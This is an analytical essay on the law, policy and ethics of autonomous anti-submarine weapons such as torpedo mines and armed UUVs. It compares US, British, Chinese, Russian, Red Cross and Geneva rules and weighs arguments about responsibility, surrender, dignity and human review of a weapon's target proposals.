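A wire-guided torpedo such as the Mk 48 seems to fall outside the directive while an operator is steering it. If the wire breaks, the torpedo goes on searching alone, and it would then probably count as semi-autonomous under the directive. That category includes homing weapons fired so that their sensors will most likely find only the selected target. A shot at a submarine that the crew has tracked for an hour easily meets that test, but a hurried shot back along the bearing of an incoming torpedo may not.

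### The 2026 rewrite and the Senate's proposal

The 2023 text was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023), who led the group that drafted the original. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. In early December, the 2023 text still seemed to be the latest public version, although the Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it.

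The memorandum mainly aims to speed up military use of AI, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A mine that can receive orders but never reply would probably not meet that definition, because its owners could not monitor it or confirm that it had carried out an order.

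Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week later to warn that a rapid update could endanger American and allied personnel, and to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing is a concern for anti-submarine weapons. After more than five years, the Pentagon still didn't know how much false alarms affected its anti-torpedo system, and a shorter process would have revealed even less.

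Other critics want clearer definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive leaves "appropriate" levels of judgement unclear. A July 2026 Just Security article on the definitions cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. This argument has some merit, since a helicopter defending a carrier and a mine in a shared strait need different kinds of supervision, but a term broad enough to suit every case gives reviewers little reason to reject any of them.

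Just Security also criticises the term "specific target group". The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack such a group once a person has selected it, and gives a particular flotilla as an example. Just Security asks what happens if a drone swarm is sent to attack a formation of tanks and they scatter before it arrives. A similar problem would arise if an officer selected four submarines leaving port together and a UUV found one boat of the same class alone two weeks later. That boat may be one of the four, or it may belong to someone else.

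Under the directive, a general class of target, such as a model of tank, is not a specific target group. A UUV with orders to attack any Kilo-class submarine is therefore autonomous, even if an officer wrote the target list. The directive sets no limit on how old a selection can be and still count. An expiry time for each selected group would fix that.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for the wider change of treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. At sea, that could cover a shore-based classifier that recommends submarines for crews to attack. The case is strong if officers approve most of the software's recommendations, because the software is then in effect choosing the targets.

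Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require weapons to have human supervision, some means of intervention or termination, and fail-safes that allow manual control. Weapons would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

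The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. The record would be especially useful for submarine hunting, where navies seldom learn what they hit. A torpedo mine's capsule normally survives the launch, so investigators could recover its recording of the contact if they could reach it on the seabed.

The requirement for a means of intervention could be much more demanding. A strict reading would rule out a submerged weapon that attacks while its communications link is down, though a looser one might accept a switch that works when conditions allow. The committee also wants the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons, so it probably didn't intend to ban most underwater ones.

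The draft would also forbid using autonomy and AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not stop an autonomous torpedo from sinking another country's missile submarine, which could also lead to nuclear war. The committee has approved the draft, but the full Senate and the House of Representatives must both pass the same text before it can become law. The Arms Control Association's account of the draft doesn't mention mines. If Congress copies the directive's scope along with its review process, Hammerhead could remain outside both the directive and the law.

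### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can mean setting limits in advance, so nobody has to approve each shot. The policy would probably allow Excalibur's successors to attack on their own within a small area for a short time. The British government has also maintained that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any.

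China has called for a ban on a narrow category of autonomous weapons that few navies would want. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks listed five features of these weapons, including that humans have no control at any stage, that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started, and that it can learn beyond what people expect. A torpedo mine with an off switch or an expiry date lacks at least one of these features. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and regulating the second group, which could allow the kind of torpedo classifier that Chinese researchers described in 2025.

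Russia says that existing law is enough and that each country should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. In December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia would presumably let each navy set the threshold, the exclusion rules and the role of the human for its own weapons.

All three countries have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful but not to publish the results. A neutral government whose submarines use the same strait as a Chinese or British UUV therefore has no right to see the UUV's threshold or test results.

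### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed new binding rules in 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces use them. It also wants humans to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

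Anti-submarine weapons meet some of these conditions better than most weapons do. Submarines are military by nature, and few civilians are found at a depth of 100 metres. The last condition is harder to meet because a submerged weapon may be out of contact for hours or days. A weapon that stays active only while it keeps receiving orders to continue would come closer to meeting it, but could still make a mistake between orders.

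Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to Just Security, the UN had called for a binding agreement by 2026. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva instead agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures in these talks, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

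The negotiators have a draft, which a group of government experts was still discussing in 2025. That year's version calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on types of target, duration, geographical area and scale where the law of war requires them. It also mentions mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation and measures against automation bias. It contains no numerical standard of confidence, and its wording on human control would allow either human consent to each attack or limits set in advance. Because one government can block a consensus, the final text is unlikely to be much stricter.

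Any new rules might also leave out naval mines. The same convention's protocol on mines, amended in 1996, covers mines on land and on beaches but excludes anti-ship mines at sea. Negotiators could exclude torpedo mines again if they think another forum should deal with them.

### How the rules apply to the proposal

The table shows how each set of rules would treat the three parts of the proposed rule. It is based on the current wording of the draft texts.

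| Rules | Confidence threshold | Exclusion rules | Human consent or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of naval warfare | Accepts one, but only as part of the duty to verify targets | Forbids attacks in neutral waters and leaves most other limits open | Leaves open |
| Hague VIII and the manuals on mines | Leave open | Require mines that break loose and torpedoes that have finished their run to become harmless | Leave open |
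| Peacetime law | Forbids an attack based on a submarine's identity alone | Accepts them, but they don't make an attack lawful | Leaves open, though somebody has to judge whether there is a case for self-defence |
| US directive of 2023 | Accepts one if testing supports it | Requires attacks to stay within the intended time and area | Accepts either or neither, usually with a senior review if the weapon can fire without consent |
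| Senate committee draft | Leaves open | Leaves most of them open | Requires supervision and a means of intervention |
| Red Cross proposals | Leave the number open but forbid unpredictable weapons | Require limits on targets, time, area and scale | Require supervision and timely deactivation |
| Geneva draft of 2025 | Leaves open | Calls for limits where the law makes them necessary | Requires human judgement and control but leaves the form open |

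A torpedo mine could fall outside several of these rules at once. It is not a contact mine, so the literal text of Hague VIII doesn't cover the capsule. The US directive excludes it because it is a mine, and the 1996 protocol excludes it because it is used at sea. The general law of naval warfare still applies, but it holds the people who used the weapon accountable and doesn't require an outside test of the classifier beforehand. A defence ministry could close most of this gap without waiting for a treaty by putting every mine that classifies its own targets through the same review as an armed UUV.

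## Arguments for and against letting the machine decide

A weapon can pass every legal review and still be wrong to use. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, a paper on the ethics of uncrewed vessels, write that "the law does not exhaust ethics". Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, helped found a group that works for arms control of robots. George Lucas, professor emeritus at the US Naval Academy, is more hopeful about robotic weapons. People who disagree about letting a machine decide, as these two do, often share most of their premises, so numbering the premises helps to find the one in dispute.

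### Submarines as the easiest case

1. A machine may choose its own targets where it will rarely kill anyone outside the fight.
2. Almost everyone aboard a submarine is a combatant, and few civilian craft are submerged.
3. So a weapon that attacks only submerged submarines will rarely kill anyone outside the fight.
4. So navies may let it choose its targets.

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons in general but accepts much of this. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he considers it highly unlikely that a weapon would mistake a civilian craft for an enemy submarine. Sparrow and Lucas add that the few civilian submarines work mostly around oil rigs and seabed cables. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues more generally that attacks on military equipment mostly require the weapon to recognise an object, and that nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian vessel for a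 combat vessel.

The claim about who is aboard is true, but civilians are not the only people outside the fight. The crew of a neutral submarine are military, yet they are no more part of the war than the crew of a trawler. Sparrow and Lucas list four hard cases: neutral warships, merchant ships, vessels that have surrendered and vessels too damaged to fight. They note that a weapon could be limited to attacking vessels that are already firing, but this would make it much less useful for closing off an area.

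The argument for letting the weapon choose its own targets holds if a navy uses it only where every submerged submarine is hostile. The weapon then avoids wrong targets mainly because of where it is used, and much less because it attacks only submarines. In a strait that several navies use, submarines are among the harder targets to leave to a machine, because some of them may not be hostile.

### Fewer mistakes than a crew

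1. The machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than crews do.
2. Insisting on a human means accepting the crews' rate of error.
3. A navy should choose whichever arrangement kills fewer people wrongly.
4. So insisting on a human costs lives.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of this view. According to Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016), Arkin argues that machines can take more risks to be sure of a target, will have better sensors, and feel neither fear nor anger. The legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller likewise compare machines with human soldiers in *Beyond the Ban*.

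Crews have a poor record of telling whose submarine they have found, but no public test shows that a machine does better. Even a machine with a lower error rate could cause more deaths if it were cheap enough for the navy to use on many more contacts. Suppose crews wrongly attack 2 of every 1,000 contacts and a machine wrongly attacks 1. If the navy goes from using crews on 1,000 contacts to using the machine on 10,000, wrongful attacks rise from 2 to 10.

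Premise 2 wrongly assumes that involving a human means replacing the machine, which would bring back the crews' error rate. A person can instead review the machine's proposals. At the same threshold, adding a reviewer can let real targets escape, and these may go on to sink ships, but it can't add wrongful attacks. The lives lost by insisting on a human would therefore mostly be those of the navy's own side and the people it protects. This harm is serious, but it differs from the one claimed in the argument.

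Premise 3 relies on judging an arrangement only by its results, an approach many philosophers reject. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that "morality demands perfection" in the duty not to kill unnecessarily, so improving on a poor record may not be enough. A supporter could instead appeal to consent, since a neutral sailor who has to cross the strait would presumably prefer the weapon less likely to sink the boat. Sparrow thinks that arguments from consent depend on the same concern with results. He may be right, but his side still has to explain why a greater risk of death for the sailor is better if a human makes the mistake.

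### A better weapon that nobody can explain

Suppose long trials in one strait show that a weapon makes half as many wrongful attacks as crews do and sinks just as many enemy submarines. But when it makes a mistake, its engineers can't find out why. Should the navy use it?

Sparrow describes three standards for judging how well machines recognise surrender, which also apply here. The weapon passes if it only has to match what crews actually achieve. It may fail if it has to match what crews would achieve by taking every reasonable care. For example, if carelessness causes three quarters of the crews' errors, careful crews would make half as many errors as the weapon. The weapon certainly fails if it has to be nearly perfect. Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards, but he thinks that people who judge by results should favour the crews' actual record, while those who see protection from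 attack as a right should demand at least the standard of reasonable care.

Engineers who don't know why the weapon errs can't predict whether it will do as well in another sea, or write a rule to exclude the cause of its errors. The weapon's errors may also fall on different people than the crews' errors would. Suppose crews would make 20 wrongful attacks, two on each of ten countries' vessels, while the weapon would make ten, all on one country's vessels. The total would halve, but that country would suffer five times as many attacks as it would from crews.

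*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies theories of knowledge to these weapons. Under the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory, people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The classifier in the imagined strait fails this test because it would give an enemy submarine and a neutral one of the same class the same score of 0.96, so when it correctly identifies an enemy there, it is partly by luck.

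People, like machines, can't always explain their mistakes. The two officers of Guardfish looked at Extractor six times and still mistook it for a Japanese submarine. Doctors also use some drugs without knowing how they work, if the trials are good enough. But a patient consents to the drug and stands to benefit from it, which isn't true of a neutral ship's crew put at risk by an autonomous weapon.

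There is still a strong case for using the weapon in the strait where the navy tested it, because the alternative would result in twice as many wrongful attacks, although the reasons for them would be better explained. The trials would do little to justify using it anywhere else.

### Where no message gets through

1. In some waters, no message can reach a weapon in time.
2. There, a navy must choose between an autonomous weapon and no weapon.
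3. With no weapon there, enemy submarines would get through and sink ships.
4. So the navy may let the machine decide.

Naval officers have long known this argument. Defense News' *Murky Waters* (2013) presents autonomy as the answer to poor underwater communication, and quotes Card, the US director of naval intelligence, as saying there were "legal implications". U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) urges the US Navy and Marine Corps to develop autonomy faster despite the ethical worries. An article from CIMSEC, a forum for naval professionals, adds that navies have long let distant subordinates use their own judgement, and that the physics of the sea is a reason to give underwater vehicles similar independence.

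The comparison with distant captains is only partly convincing. A captain who is out of contact can weigh a rumour of a ceasefire and may face a court martial for getting it wrong. The tradition of leaving decisions to captains supports trusting experienced people, which is different from trusting a classifier.

The lack of a communications link is also often a choice, since many weapons could surface or transmit but navies prefer them to stay hidden. Sparrow and Lucas point out that an uncrewed vehicle has no crew to protect, so its owners could require it to use active sonar, surface or wait for permission before attacking. On the strictest version of this view, a fully autonomous attack would always be unethical. They reply that losing the vehicle matters militarily and that other people's lives may depend on its mission. Both replies are persuasive for a vehicle guarding a troopship,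 but less so for one that could safely follow its contact for another hour.

Premise 2 leaves out crewed submarines, aircraft and UUVs that only track and report. The choice is often between an autonomous weapon and one of these alternatives, which may be scarce, expensive or dangerous for crews. The argument is strongest for a wartime barrier across a passage that only enemy submarines use, which is close to the job planners intended for CAPTOR.

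### Who answers for a mistake

1. Using lethal force is wrong unless someone can fairly answer for each wrongful death.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could control and foresee.
3. Nobody controls or foresees a machine's particular errors, and a machine can't bear blame.
4. So using such a machine is wrong.

Philosophers call this problem a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias used in 2004 and Sparrow applied to weapons in 2007. Others, including the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, reply that the person who authorises the weapon's release is responsible. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that only people can attack, in law or in philosophy. On this view, the weapon just executes a process, as a guided missile does, and any breach of the law stems from the choices of whoever deployed it.

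Premise 1 would rule out much of ordinary warfare. It is hard to name one person who deserves the blame for the loss of Extractor, for example, but few would conclude that submarines shouldn't carry torpedoes. An opponent of autonomous weapons could more plausibly say that it is wrong to adopt a system that makes such deaths routine.

The mistake in premise 3 is to confuse a particular error with the risk of error. An officer who can't foresee that a weapon will hit a particular neutral submarine on a particular night can still foresee roughly how often a calibrated classifier will be wrong. People are often held responsible for risks they take with others' lives, such as speeding past a school.

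The difficulty is that many people contribute to this risk. A minister sets the threshold, engineers calibrate the classifier, intelligence staff estimate the base rate and an officer loads the map. Britain's armed forces have a partial remedy. Named "duty holders" accept risks to life, and a more senior person must accept graver risks. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and his co-authors find that this system works poorly for AI. Some authorities certify that equipment is safe and others that people can use it safely, but neither group is equipped to check what a model has learned from its training data. The navy could still name someone to answer for an armed UUV, but that person might be accepting a risk that nobody had properly measured.

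### Orders given in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders make their decisions before the weapon leaves and record them in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander would prepare with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would watch the weapon carry out simulated missions at a pace people can follow, with fast missions slowed down and slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, sped up. The commander would then sign a directive setting out the permitted missions and conditions, the legal obligations, the acceptable risks and who is responsible for each function. At sea, the weapon would compare the situations it encountered with the scenarios in the directive and keep a record for later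 review.

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* describes a related project in which software checks mission orders for ambiguity and contradictions. This check would catch an order to attack inside an excluded area, but not an error in the area's boundary on the map.

Devitt holds that a commander is responsible only if they are free to decide, properly informed and able to judge the matter. A commander who received only the manufacturer's favourable test results would not meet those conditions.

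Care directives have a discouraging record in medicine, as Devitt acknowledges. Patients' conditions change quickly, and there is plenty of evidence that the directives don't improve the outcomes that matter. Devitt thinks machines may be easier to plan for, because people can limit what a machine does and it won't deviate from its orders. But a doctor at the bedside can notice that a directive doesn't fit the situation, and nobody is with the UUV to do the same. Commanders also make decisions about strangers, unlike patients, who make them about their own bodies.

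In the hypothetical strait, a directive would have saved the neutral submarine only if someone had considered beforehand what would happen if one of the same class as the enemy's came through.

Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, points out that even weapons that search for their own targets attack only what fits parameters that people have programmed. The officer who approves the threshold and rules therefore makes a targeting decision, but it applies to everything that fits them rather than to a particular vessel. It can include vessels the officer never thought of. Similarly, legislators who pass a speeding law make a decision about drivers without convicting any of them.

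Sparrow concludes that if launching the weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, the officer who launches it has also attacked vessels that have surrendered. The same reasoning applies to neutral vessels. To avoid this awkward conclusion, the officer has to say that the weapon carried out the attack, which reopens the responsibility gap. The best solution is to make the area so small and the time so short that the target description fits only vessels the officer has in mind.

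### Killing by score

1. Killing shows respect for its victims only if a person decides to attack them.
2. When a weapon attacks because a score passes a threshold, no person makes that decision.
3. So the weapon kills without respect.
4. Killing without respect is wrong, even if the victims are lawful targets.

*Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, collects several objections to these weapons based on human dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro wants to prohibit them to preserve "human morality, dignity, justice, and law", and Human Rights Watch also appeals to dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity". But Heyns was writing about law enforcement, and police suspects have stronger protection than the crew of an enemy warship.

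Sparrow gives the most careful defence of the argument. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that the duty to attack only legitimate targets rests on respect for people's humanity, including the enemy's. He concedes that the strongest version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If an officer kills and the robot is only the weapon, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as does the proper treatment of enemy dead. He still thinks the convention is strong enough to justify demanding a ban.

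The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves answered Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* in a 2016 paper of the same name, arguing that the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is an illusion. In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Lim objects that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what needs to be proved. Sharkey (2018) advises opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone, because other weapons compromise it too. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* questions whether taking humans out of war is a loss, since anger and the desire for revenge lead people to commit war crimes.

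Even when a human crew torpedoes a submarine, it usually knows the target as a sound and a line on a screen, and nobody considers the sailors individually. If that is respectful enough, respect requires only that a person chose to attack that vessel.

An old contact mine doesn't meet even this requirement, because nobody chooses which ship it sinks. Suppose a navy adds a classifier that can only stop the mine from exploding. Everyone who crosses the minefield is at least as safe as before, so it would be strange if the classifier made using the mine less respectful of them. Anyone who objects to the new mine has to object to the old one too, or find some other difference between them.

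Sparrow places weapons on a spectrum from landmines to human beings, and calls them "autonomous" only if they are so complex that people can't be sure what they will attack or why, even when they work perfectly. Such complexity is a good reason for caution, but it is hard to see how it insults the victim. Mobility matters more than complexity, because ships can avoid a charted minefield but not a UUV that follows them.

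The most important difference between autonomous weapons and contact mines may be where navies are willing to use them. Few navies would lay contact mines in a strait that friendly vessels use, but a navy might send an autonomous weapon there if it trusted the weapon's classifier to distinguish them from enemy submarines. Any friendly vessel the classifier misidentified would have been safer when navies had only contact mines, because they probably would not have laid them there.

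Sparrow's appeal to convention is, for now, weaker under water than on land. Sparrow and Lucas observe that the CAPTOR mine entered service without much international outcry. They warn against reading too much into this, because the mine stayed in one place, threatened only submarines and had never killed a bystander. Opinion could change if an autonomous weapon attacked a ferry.

### Surrendering to a mine

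1. It is wrong to attack an enemy who has surrendered, or to leave an enemy no way to surrender.
2. A submarine surrenders by underwater telephone, or by surfacing, flying a white flag and sending its crew on deck or into boats.
3. A mine or UUV may not recognise these signals, and the submarine may not know it is there.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons against submarines.

The best reply is that crewed submarines also attack without warning, and that combatants don't normally have to offer an enemy the chance to surrender before attacking. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that people who want to surrender must make it clear. A submarine that is still submerged has usually not done so, and a depth ceiling on the torpedo can protect one that has surfaced. Sparrow himself concludes that attacks on submerged submarines rarely, if ever, raise this problem.

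This reply gets weaker the longer the weapon is at sea. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A Mk 48 torpedo might run for 40 minutes at its maximum range, according to the published figures he cites. If the target surrendered during that time, destroying it would be a tragedy but not a crime, because it was a legitimate target when the crew fired. When a UUV has been on patrol for weeks, nobody has checked whether the particular submarine it finds has surrendered. The submarine's government may have accepted a ceasefire and ordered it home.

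Sparrow remains undecided about such weapons. If the chance of hitting a surrendered target were low enough, an officer might be able to accept responsibility for it. But Sparrow still feels it would be wrong to launch something that might strike months later, whether or not the target had surrendered. The law forbids ordering that there be no survivors, but it is unclear whether armed forces must keep open a way to surrender or only avoid closing it deliberately.

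One way for a submarine to surrender to an autonomous weapon would be a "surrender beacon", a device that sends an agreed signal. A captain could switch it on without knowing whether a weapon was nearby. But an enemy could also use it to get past the weapon and then carry on fighting. Faking surrender is illegal, but an uncrewed underwater vehicle can't board the submarine or take prisoners, so the deception might go unpunished. To guard against this, the weapon could be programmed to accept the signal only if the submarine surfaced and stayed on the surface, where other forces could find it.

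Helping survivors after an attack raises a similar problem. By long custom, seafarers help anyone lost at sea, including enemies, if they can do so without serious danger to themselves. Sparrow and Lucas argue that this duty might be stricter for a large UUV because it has no crew to endanger. It could release life rafts or a locator beacon, though this might reveal its position.

### No crew to lose

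1. Leaders hesitate to order dangerous missions partly because their own people might die.
2. Uncrewed weapons remove that reason to hesitate.
3. So leaders will order more such missions and more attacks.
4. More of them make wars likelier and crises harder to control.

According to Lim, one standard argument for banning autonomous weapons is that they make it easier to go to war. Sparrow and Lucas expect governments to be more willing to send uncrewed vessels than crewed ones into waters where they might provoke a military response, which gives coastal states reason to find uncrewed vessels more threatening.

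Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher reply in *Out of the Loop* that the law of war has never required a "fair fight", and that countries have an interest in reducing the risk to their own forces. Sparrow and Lucas agree that removing crews where possible is arguably a moral duty because submarine work is so dangerous. A government does owe this to its sailors, but the argument Schmitt and Thurnher are answering is about restraint rather than fairness, so their reply doesn't refute it.

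A better objection is that the same argument applies to cruise missiles and remotely controlled drones, which don't choose their own targets. Autonomy makes the problem worse mainly because leaders may be unable to recall the weapon when a crisis eases.

Uncrewed weapons can also calm a crisis. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But this helps only when the machine is what was destroyed. When a UUV sinks a submarine without risk to the attacker's own people, the other side loses a whole crew and perhaps part of its nuclear deterrent.

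These weapons could harm trade without firing. Sparrow and Lucas warn that merchant ships may avoid waters where autonomous weapons operate, even if the risk of an accidental attack is tiny.

### The reviewer who never refuses

Two hypothetical weapons have the same classifier, threshold and map. One attacks without human approval. The other needs an officer's consent for each attack, and the officer has approved all 200 attacks it has proposed so far. Is the second weapon morally better?

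An officer who has approved all 200 targets proposed by an autonomous anti-submarine weapon may have examined each one carefully and found them all correct. But if 5% of the proposals were wrong and the officer could catch 80% of those, the chance of no refusals would be about 1 in 3,500. Either the weapon's classifier is wrong much less than 5% of the time, or the officer isn't really reviewing its proposals. The navy can find out by including known false contacts among the proposals and checking whether the officer refuses them.

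If the officer approves everything by reflex, the two weapons make the same attacks whenever the link works. Human approval then adds little respect for the people killed. It may also make responsibility less fair, because the officer could become what Devitt calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it.

Even this officer makes some difference. The second weapon holds fire when the link fails. The officer might also refuse proposal 201 after learning something that no classifier can detect from sound, such as that the war had ended that morning.
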